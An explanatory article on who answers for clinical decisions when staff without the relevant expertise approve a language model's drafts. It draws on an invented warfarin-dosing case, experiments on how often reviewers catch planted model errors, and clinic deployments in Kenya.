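# Clinical accountability when a non-expert reviews a language model's advice

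## What does clinical accountability require, and who counts as a non-expert reviewer?

Clinical accountability is the obligation of those who provide health care to explain their decisions, answer for them, and put things right when a decision turns out to be wrong. A patient, an employer, a professional regulator or a court can demand that explanation. The person who owed it used to be, usually, the one who had worked out what to do. Now a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft the diagnosis or the dose for a member of staff to read and approve, so the person who owes the explanation may not have worked out what to do.

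That staff member is the reviewer, and the recorded approval is the sign-off. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule that a qualified clinician must check all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. The rule works well enough when the reviewer could have answered the question alone. A non-expert reviewer is someone who could not reliably have answered it alone.

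### How language models enter care

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in the United States in January and early February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Physicians also used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), summarise patients' charts (28%), draft replies to patients' online messages (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%). The questions covered AI of every kind, but most of these are writing tasks, which suit language models. Only physicians took part, so the figures leave out the nurses, receptionists and health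 workers who may also be reading drafts.

A person can review a model's output before or after it is used. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop", in which a person looks at the output and decides whether and how to use it. In the second, "human-on-the-loop", the software starts the action and staff look at it later. For example, a nurse could approve each prescription renewal request, or software could renew prescriptions and a doctor could check a selection afterwards.

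### A nurse, a draft and a warfarin dose

Warfarin is a tablet that slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause bleeding, sometimes in the brain. Clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR). A higher INR means the blood clots more slowly, and the target for most patients is between 2 and 3.

In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse works in a rural clinic that has no pharmacist, and the clinic's doctor is at another site and answers the phone when he can. Her patient is a 72-year-old man who takes 5 mg of warfarin a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. His last INR was 2.4. Yesterday he started a seven-day course of sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection. The nurse asks the clinic's language model what to do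 about the warfarin. Its draft reply, which is clear and polite, recommends keeping him on 5 mg because his results have been stable, and repeating the INR in four weeks. Below the draft is an "approve" button.

The draft is wrong. *Drug Interactions*, UC San Diego Health's reference table for clinicians, lists an expected 25–50% reduction in the warfarin dose with sulfamethoxazole. For this man, that means 2.5 to 3.75 mg a day, with a repeat test within days rather than weeks. In a teaching case from Consultant360's *Potential Interactions with Warfarin Treatment*, a physician who wants to give the same antibiotic to a patient on warfarin faces the same questions as the nurse: whether to change the dose, by how much, and when to test again.

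She could not rely on a general rule about antibiotics, because their effects on warfarin differ. In the San Diego table, metronidazole calls for the same 25–50% cut in the warfarin dose, but rifampin can raise the warfarin requirement two- to fivefold, and fluoroquinolones may make little difference in a patient who is not systemically ill. Cutting the dose also carries a risk. The Hospitalist's *Antibiotic interactions* describes a study of 20 patients who took metronidazole with warfarin. Of those who stayed on their usual dose, 46% reached an INR above 4, compared with none of those who reduced it, but two patients in the reduced group fell below their target INR. Twenty patients are too few to estimate either risk precisely, but the results show why a reviewer can't assume that cutting the dose is safe.

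### Accountability, blame, professional answerability and liability

If the man bleeds, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several different things.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about European officials, but its definition also fits a clinic. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify what he did to a forum, such as a superior, a court or a professional body. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. He also argues that openness is not enough, since publishing a record doesn't hold anyone to account until a particular forum examines it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) argues that patients should also be able to find out who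 answers for an AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it, and obtain a correction or remedy. Someone can be accountable in this sense without having done anything wrong. A ward manager who was on leave when a colleague gave the wrong dose may still have to explain it to the family and change the procedure.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates it from the duties that come with a role and from having caused something. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without checking the patient's allergy record has done something blameworthy, even if the patient happens not to be allergic. In that case there is no injury to compensate, and she will probably never have to explain what she did.

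Clinicians are professionally answerable to the body that licenses them. The *Accountability and delegation guide* from Britain's Royal College of Nursing (RCN) describes a night shift on which one nurse covered a colleague's patients for two hours. She said she had delegated one patient's observations to a support worker. Nobody carried them out, and the patient died. The regulator's panel found that she had taken no steps to make sure the work was done, and that her colleague had recorded vital signs nobody had taken. Both lost their registration. The first nurse lost hers over a task she said she had given to someone else, and the penalty provided no compensation to the family.

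Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who is not morally to blame. In many legal systems a hospital has to pay for the negligence of a nurse it employs even if its managers trained and supervised her properly.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes three questions that can have different answers when software advises a human decision-maker: who is to blame, who made the decision, and who can justify it. Someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly. The second question is the least familiar. Zeiser's example is a recruiter who follows a ranking of candidates without knowing how the software weighed experience against other skills. Value judgements she never endorsed have shaped the choice, so it is less hers. A warfarin dose also involves a value judgement,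 because any dose trades the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke. The nurse who approves 5 mg has not made that judgement and may not know that the dose depends on one.

### What a person needs in order to be held responsible

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that those affected by a decision may rightly ask why it was made, and that the person responsible should be able to give them reasons.

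The nurse can reject the draft, but how much control that gives her depends on what she can do next. If she cannot reach the doctor and the patient has to leave soon, rejecting the draft leaves her with no dose to offer him. Duke Health's summary of a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen lists four things a reviewer needs for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. Three of the four do not depend on clinical expertise, so a busy professor of haematology could lack them too.

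Non-expert reviewers are weakest on knowledge, and philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a man who presses what he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless it was his own fault, say because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that this earlier lapse counts against him only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, a view that would excuse a great many people. Others require less, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* raises the possibility that a mere capacity for awareness is enough.

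Clinical practice is closer to the view that a person needs only the knowledge or the ability to get it. Suppose the interaction table is on the clinic's computer. A nurse who has learned that antibiotics can disturb warfarin has a reason to open it, and can fairly be held accountable if she doesn't. If nobody ever taught her that, she has no reason to look. She can more often be expected to know the limits of her own competence. The RCN guide gives staff ten questions to ask before accepting a task from a colleague, including whether they have the skills and knowledge for it, and they should decline unless they can answer yes to all ten. The guide is about tasks passed between human colleagues, but the same principle applies here. A non-expert reviewer may be blameless for not knowing the right dose and still be at fault for not escalating the case to someone who would know.

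Accountability also requires reasons. Coeckelbergh worries about a judge who cannot explain why an opaque system recommended a longer sentence. A language model creates a slightly different problem because it supplies plenty of reasons. The nurse can tell the patient that his dose stays the same because his results have been stable, so in Bovens's terms she can give an account. She has difficulty at the next stage, when somebody asks whether she considered the antibiotic.

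### Expertise depends on the question

None of this follows job titles closely. A nurse who runs a warfarin clinic is an expert on this dose, and most orthopaedic surgeons are not. Both might be lost if the draft concerned chemotherapy. The people who may find themselves reviewing a model's advice differ a good deal in what they could make of the warfarin draft:

- A patient or carer knows which tablets he is really taking, which the chart may not show, but seldom what they do in combination. *Generating Real‐World Evidence* counts only health-system staff as the human in the loop. Yet 30% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey believed that most of their patients were using AI, and when a patient consults a chatbot at home he is the only reviewer there is.
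- Clerical staff who send out messages or process renewals can catch a wrong name or a dose that does not match the last prescription.
- A community health worker, usually someone with short training who visits households, can recognise bleeding and follow a written rule about when to refer.
- Nurses and clinical officers (non-physicians who diagnose and treat common illnesses in many African countries) vary the most. Some adjust warfarin every day and others never do.
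- A junior doctor has probably learned that the interaction exists and may not remember how large it is.
- A generalist, such as a family doctor, often manages warfarin and may well be the expert in this case.
- A specialist outside the field, a dermatologist for instance, might know less about it than the family doctor, though colleagues may be slower to question her signature.
- A specialist within the field, such as a haematologist or an anticoagulation pharmacist, could set the dose without the model.

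Professional policy so far only partly addresses what expertise a reviewer needs. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American Medical Association called for physicians "with appropriate expertise" to review insurers' coverage decisions. For care itself, the association's chief executive spoke of guidance by a physician who understands the patient's individual needs, which is a different qualification.

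### Automation bias

A reviewer may accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts, and experience reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose definition of the bias is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, divided the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not raise it. The novice in *Deciding with the machine* (2026) makes an error of omission by delaying a report of a patient's decline because the system had flagged nothing. The warfarin draft could lead to both kinds of error, since it recommends the wrong dose and leaves out the antibiotic. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare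 Research and Quality links the bias to time pressure and heavy workloads, and adds that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong.

The term "automation bias" doesn't fit the non-expert well. An expert who approves a flawed draft has set aside something she knew, but the nurse may have had no contrary evidence in mind and no judgement of her own to override. If so, she is more dependent than biased. A training course on resisting automation bias would not give her the knowledge she needs to question the draft, though it might prompt her to look something up.

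### The signature can outlast the ability to check

There is still a decent case for asking her to sign. Her signature tells the patient who approved the decision, and she may read more carefully if she knows her name will be on it. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (2026), written for hospital doctors, holds that a model's help changes the clinician's mental work but does not eliminate it, and that the physician remains ultimately responsible. This is reasonable for a physician who can do that work.

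Critics question how often human review is an effective safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, regard human review as more symbolic reassurance than real protection. *Beyond Automation* (2026) objects to assigning responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithm's work. These are arguments about how review is set up, and measurement is needed to establish how many errors reviewers catch.

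Clinicians may also become less able to check a model's advice over time, even though they are still required to sign off on it. Of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's question on skills, 70% were seriously concerned that AI would cause students and trainees to lose theirs. Meanwhile, models keep improving. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. Many specialists would also count as non-expert reviewers on such tasks.

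When the nurse in the rural clinic presses "approve", the chart records a dose, a time and her name. A haematologist's approval would have left the same kind of entry. By approving, she commits herself to explaining a decision that she did not work out and could not check. Unless the clinic recorded something more, nobody reading the chart later could tell that she had neither worked out the decision nor been able to check it.

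## How often do reviewers catch a model's errors, and how much does expertise help?

Researchers usually measure a catch rate by giving reviewers a mix of correct and deliberately wrong outputs, then counting how many of the wrong ones they stop or correct. Most of the experiments below tested doctors, and a few tested the public. None tested a nurse with a dosing question, so any figure for the nurse in the rural clinic is an inference from people who know either more or less than she does.

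### Primary care physicians and four wrong drafts

The experiment closest to her situation is by Biro and colleagues (2025). They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The physicians could edit a draft before they "sent" it. Four drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

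According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts on average, so they caught about a third. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to fix each of the four errors, and only one physician fixed all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35–45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each of these drafts but left the error in. An edit is therefore fairly weak evidence that the reviewer checked the medical content.

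These physicians were expert reviewers. Recognising a possible clot or a very sick child is ordinary work in primary care, and most of them could presumably have answered the messages alone. So reviewers who have the relevant knowledge can also have a low catch rate. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to how well they had done.

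The experiment was small, though, and four errors cannot represent all the mistakes a model makes. It also had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, some of whom might have missed the ketoacidosis too.

### Does training in AI help?

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how language models fail. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

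Physicians offered error-free recommendations from the model scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered recommendations containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The group offered flawed recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases rather than 90.5%. Physicians could choose whether to look at the model's advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

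The trial cannot show whether the course helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The physicians in the comparison group also had good advice rather than no advice, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the others missed rather than harm from being misled. But the scores cover six cases and only three had flawed advice, so the loss on those three was probably larger than the 14-point average.

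A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Physicians who also saw a rating of how likely each recommendation was to be accurate scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. This suggests that physicians with the same training could do better when shown which recommendations needed closer checking.

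### Errors the reviewer would have made anyway

A reviewer who approves a model's wrong diagnosis may have deferred to the model or may have reached the same diagnosis independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to distinguish these cases in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

In one study, 13 family physicians from Madrid's regional health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty. In 140 of the 260 consultations, picked at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran but the physicians could not see its output. The physicians could not consult reference works in either condition, which makes the unassisted condition harder than real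 practice.

The assistant helped overall. Physicians listed up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. But the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis was the same wrong one.

Taken alone, the 57% looks like a measure of automation bias. The hidden suggestions make it less dramatic. They were wrong in 47 of the unassisted consultations, and physicians who had never seen them made the same mistake in 19 (40%). The adjusted difference of 17 points may be over-reliance, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so it may also be chance. With 13 physicians the study could hardly have settled the matter. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is also among the authors' affiliations.)

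Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second reader reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician working alone is wrong in 95, the model is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 7. A clinician who relied purely on her own knowledge could catch at most 60 of the model's 75 errors (80%), because she would be wrong on the other 15 too.

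A non-expert can catch fewer of the model's errors. If the nurse has never learned how sulfamethoxazole affects warfarin, she might also have kept the patient on 5 mg, and so would agree with the draft. That agreement could be worthless if she told the model her plan first, because the model may have repeated it. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. Those figures come from a later analysis of only 58 cases, but they are a reason for her not to type "I'm planning to keep him on 5 mg" before asking for advice.

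### Experience under wrong advice

The best-known measurement of how expertise protects a reviewer is older and involves no language model. In fact it involves no AI. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

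| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. A hospital that judged its reviewers only on those cases would therefore learn little about which of them it could rely on when the system was wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The size of the effect may be different in a real clinic, because the rate of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers.

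*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so the tendency to follow incorrect advice is not specific to machines. A nurse who habitually defers to the doctor's instructions might defer to a model's draft in much the same way.

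Omissions are harder to catch, and the warfarin draft contains one. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately full of difficult cases, so the numbers are rough, but the missing prompts seem to have made readers less likely to notice cancers they could otherwise have found.

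Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that scored clinical notes. With one scoring method, the faulty note ranked below the same note without the error 89% of the time when something had been added or altered, but 57% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%.

### Doctors outside their specialty

Expertise has another effect, which pulls the other way. People who know less have more to gain from advice that is right.

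Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 physicians at a large hospital in Sichuan, China. Seven had recently finished residency, seven were attending physicians from other specialties, seven were attending haematologists, and seven were consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease three times, first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

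The recent trainees and the doctors from other specialties improved significantly once they saw the list. The haematologists, who had started much higher, did not. Before the model's help the two less expert groups scored significantly worse than the haematologists, and afterwards the researchers could detect no difference. (With seven people in a group, a moderate difference could easily escape detection.)

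When the model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. Some of the unchanged answers may already have been right, but the gains depended on the model being right.

The physicians rated the unhelpful outputs lower, but they gave these ratings after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show that physicians could tell good advice from bad without knowing the diagnosis, as a reviewer in a clinic would have to.

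The doctors from other specialties in this study were highly qualified non-expert reviewers, and with the model's help they performed nearly as well as specialists. However, their task was easier than the nurse's. A doctor who sees ten candidate diagnoses may recognise the right one even if she would never have thought of it, whereas the nurse sees a single dose, without the correct one to compare it with.

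### Seniority does not always predict who benefits

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that seeing a model's suggestions raised diagnostic accuracy by about 25 percentage points among both intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians. The 27 intermediate and 15 senior physicians diagnosed 40 written cases alone, then again after seeing the suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% in the intermediate group and from 58.7% to 83.3% in the senior group. Seniority did not significantly predict the size of the benefit (P = 0.10).

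The likely reason is that the seniors had plenty of room to improve. They diagnosed fewer than 60% of the cases unaided, whereas the haematologists in Sichuan were working on diseases of their own specialty and started with high scores. The reviewer's knowledge of the particular case seems to be what matters. Some of the gain may not come from the model, though, because each physician went over the same cases twice in one day, and reconsidering a case can by itself improve an answer.

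Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the quarter of physicians who did worst without the assistant gained 34.8 points with it, while the top quarter did not measurably improve. Physicians gained 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases, but did 7.7 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter.

These patterns are plausible, but the method exaggerates them because the researchers ranked physicians by their unassisted results in the same experiment. A physician who happened to draw hard cases without the assistant would count as weak, and would then seem to improve with it once he drew more typical cases. The same problem affects the ranking of cases. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these findings only as hypotheses for further study.

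Expertise therefore matters more when the model's advice is wrong than when it is right. A non-expert who usually defers to the model will do nearly as well as the model when its advice is right. But she will usually follow wrong advice too, and the two cases may feel the same to her.

### Patients and the public

The largest experiment with members of the public, the least expert reviewers, had discouraging results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to work through medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

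Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. People using the models chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of this happened because participants often left things out when describing the problem, not because they failed to review the advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but in roughly half of those the participant's final answer did not include one.

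The participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, and the share was only slightly higher, at 38.7%, among those the participants finally listed.

Some of the errors were impossible to spot from a single conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant, however, held back a detail and later used it to test the conditions the model proposed, which is a sensible check that needs no medical training.

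Studies that ask people to rate answers give similar results. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay readers who did not know the source rated low-accuracy AI answers as comparable to doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians clearly distinguished the better model from the worse ones, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The ten laypeople had an average age of about 25 and do not represent the public, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clear answer is correct.

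### From a catch rate to a residual error rate

A catch rate alone does not tell a clinic how many wrong drafts will reach its patients. That also depends on how often the model is wrong and on how often the reviewer damages advice that was right. Three quantities are enough for a simple calculation:

- *e* is the model's error rate, the share of its drafts that are wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of those wrong drafts that the reviewer stops or corrects.
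- *h* is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils.

Of all drafts, a share *e* is wrong, and the reviewer lets through a share (1 − *c*) of those. The remaining share (1 − *e*) is correct, and the reviewer turns a share *h* of those into wrong ones. Adding the two gives the residual error rate:

**residual error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h***

Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts and 400 of them (4%) are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, a little below the rate in Biro's experiment, and never spoils a correct one. She stops 120 wrong drafts, and the clinic releases the other 280. Her review usefully lowers the error rate from 4% to 2.8%, but each of the 280 wrong drafts now carries a clinician's approval.

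The 4% is an illustration, since error rates vary with the model and the task. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, which lowers *e*, but the number of released errors may not fall in proportion because *c* may fall too. Wrong advice made up 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment and half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of Qazi's trial. A reviewer who meets one error in a hundred drafts may be less watchful than one who meets one in five. However, *c* could also be higher in practice than in experiments, because researchers may plant subtler errors than a model typically makes, and a clinician treating a real patient may take more care than a volunteer.

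The formula also counts all errors equally. A typo in a drug's name and a missed case of ketoacidosis each add one to the total, so a clinic would need to run the calculation separately for errors that could cause serious harm.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Assuming *h* is zero is generous. For example, the nurse might learn from the warfarin episode that antibiotics are dangerous with warfarin. The following week, a patient who is otherwise well starts a fluoroquinolone, and the model correctly advises leaving his warfarin dose unchanged. She reduces it to be safe, which raises his risk of a stroke.

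Review does more harm than good when the reviewer spoils more drafts than she fixes, that is, when (1 − *e*)*h* is greater than *ec*. With a 4% error rate (*e*) and a 30% catch rate (*c*), she fixes 120 drafts out of 10,000. If she also spoils 120 of the 9,600 correct drafts, or 1.25% of them (*h*), review has no net benefit.

| Wrong before review, per 10,000 drafts | Catch rate | Share of correct drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
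|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30% | 0% | 280 |
| 400 | 30% | 1% | 376 |
| 400 | 30% | 3% | 568 |
| 400 | 80% | 1% | 176 |
| 100 | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 169 |

In the last row, the model has improved and only 100 drafts are wrong, so the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil. With the same 30% catch rate, the reviewer now breaks even when they spoil about 0.3% of the correct drafts, or one in 330.

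There is some evidence that *h* can be far higher than that when reviewers are less accurate than the model. In the orthopaedic study, the model alone diagnosed 90% of the cases correctly, while the intermediate physicians reached 68.8% after seeing its suggestions. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have been wrong in about 24% of the cases it got right. For the senior physicians, the minimum is about 7%. The true figures are higher if the physicians caught some of the model's errors, as they probably did.

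The results from Madrid allow a rough estimate of both *c* and *h*. The assistant's leading suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it in 73 of those, leaving up to 16 spoiled answers, or 18%. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 79 consultations, so they were right in at most six of the 51 where the assistant was wrong, a catch rate of no more than 12%. When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, physicians were right in up to 14 of 47 such cases, or 30%. Across the 140 assisted consultations, the physicians' first diagnosis was wrong in 61 and the assistant's leading suggestion in 51.

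That comparison may favor the assistant, because it could mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely while the physician could put only one first. When physicians could name up to three diagnoses, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the physicians and the assistant working alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the earlier trial usually cited on this problem, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why those with access scored so far below GPT-4 alone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which clinicians and language models together did not reliably outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

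The orthopaedic physicians did much better with the model's help than without it, so these results don't mean that doctors should avoid the models. But the assisted physicians still did worse than the model alone. A hospital could therefore judge the model a success if it compares assisted doctors with unassisted ones, or question what the doctors add if it compares them with the model. Both comparisons come from written cases with agreed answers, where nobody has to examine the patient or notice that the chart is out of date, so they leave out some of what doctors contribute.

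A non-expert who is less accurate than the model reduces errors only if she can tell which drafts are likely to be wrong. Suppose a nurse reviews 10,000 of the model's dosing drafts, of which 4% are wrong, and she would set the wrong dose 20% of the time on her own. If she replaces 1,000 drafts at random with her own answers, she removes 40 wrong drafts and introduces 200 errors, so the total rises from 400 to 560. To lower the total, the drafts she replaces would have to be wrong more than 20% of the time, which is five times the average rate.

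A non-expert reviewer may be able to spot a draft that is likely to be wrong without knowing the right dose. If a patient told her that he started an antibiotic yesterday and the model's draft doesn't mention it, the draft is far more suspect than an average one. Any dose she chose herself might also be wrong, so it is better for her to stop the draft and ask the doctor, which catches the error without replacing it with a guess.

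False alarms then waste time but don't spoil correct advice. If she catches 30% of the wrong drafts this way and also queries 10% of the correct ones, she stops 120 errors and makes 960 unnecessary calls, or eight for every error caught. The doctor at the other site, who answers when he can, would have to tolerate that many calls.

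## What happens in working clinics when staff use a model's advice?

In a working clinic, researchers have to compare what staff write, or how patients fare, with and without the model, because nobody has planted errors. Several teams have done this in Kenya, Nigeria and China. In Kenya and Nigeria, the staff using the model were not doctors.

### Who commits first

In the warfarin case, the model writes a draft and the nurse then approves it. A clinic could instead have the nurse type her own plan first, "continue 5 mg, repeat INR in four weeks". The software would then check it against the chart and display a warning about the antibiotic.

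Responsibility is easier to trace when the clinician commits to a plan before seeing the model's warning, provided that the software keeps the original plan. The chart can then show her plan, the warning and what she did next, whereas if she approves a draft, it may show only the approved dose. If she planned 5 mg, saw the warning and kept 5 mg, the decision is plainly hers. If she planned a sensible dose reduction but dropped it after a mistaken warning, an investigator could see where the error came in.

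She is still a reviewer in this arrangement, because the warning is also a model's advice and she has to decide whether to believe it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which works in human-first order. Whenever an officer finishes typing in a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on, though she can leave her plan unchanged.

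One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope when she examined an infant. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the sign on any other day and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown but didn't display them. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits on five-point scales, with a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it.

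The ratings call for some caution. The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompted officers to write longer ones. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would by chance. OpenAI also funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the raters.

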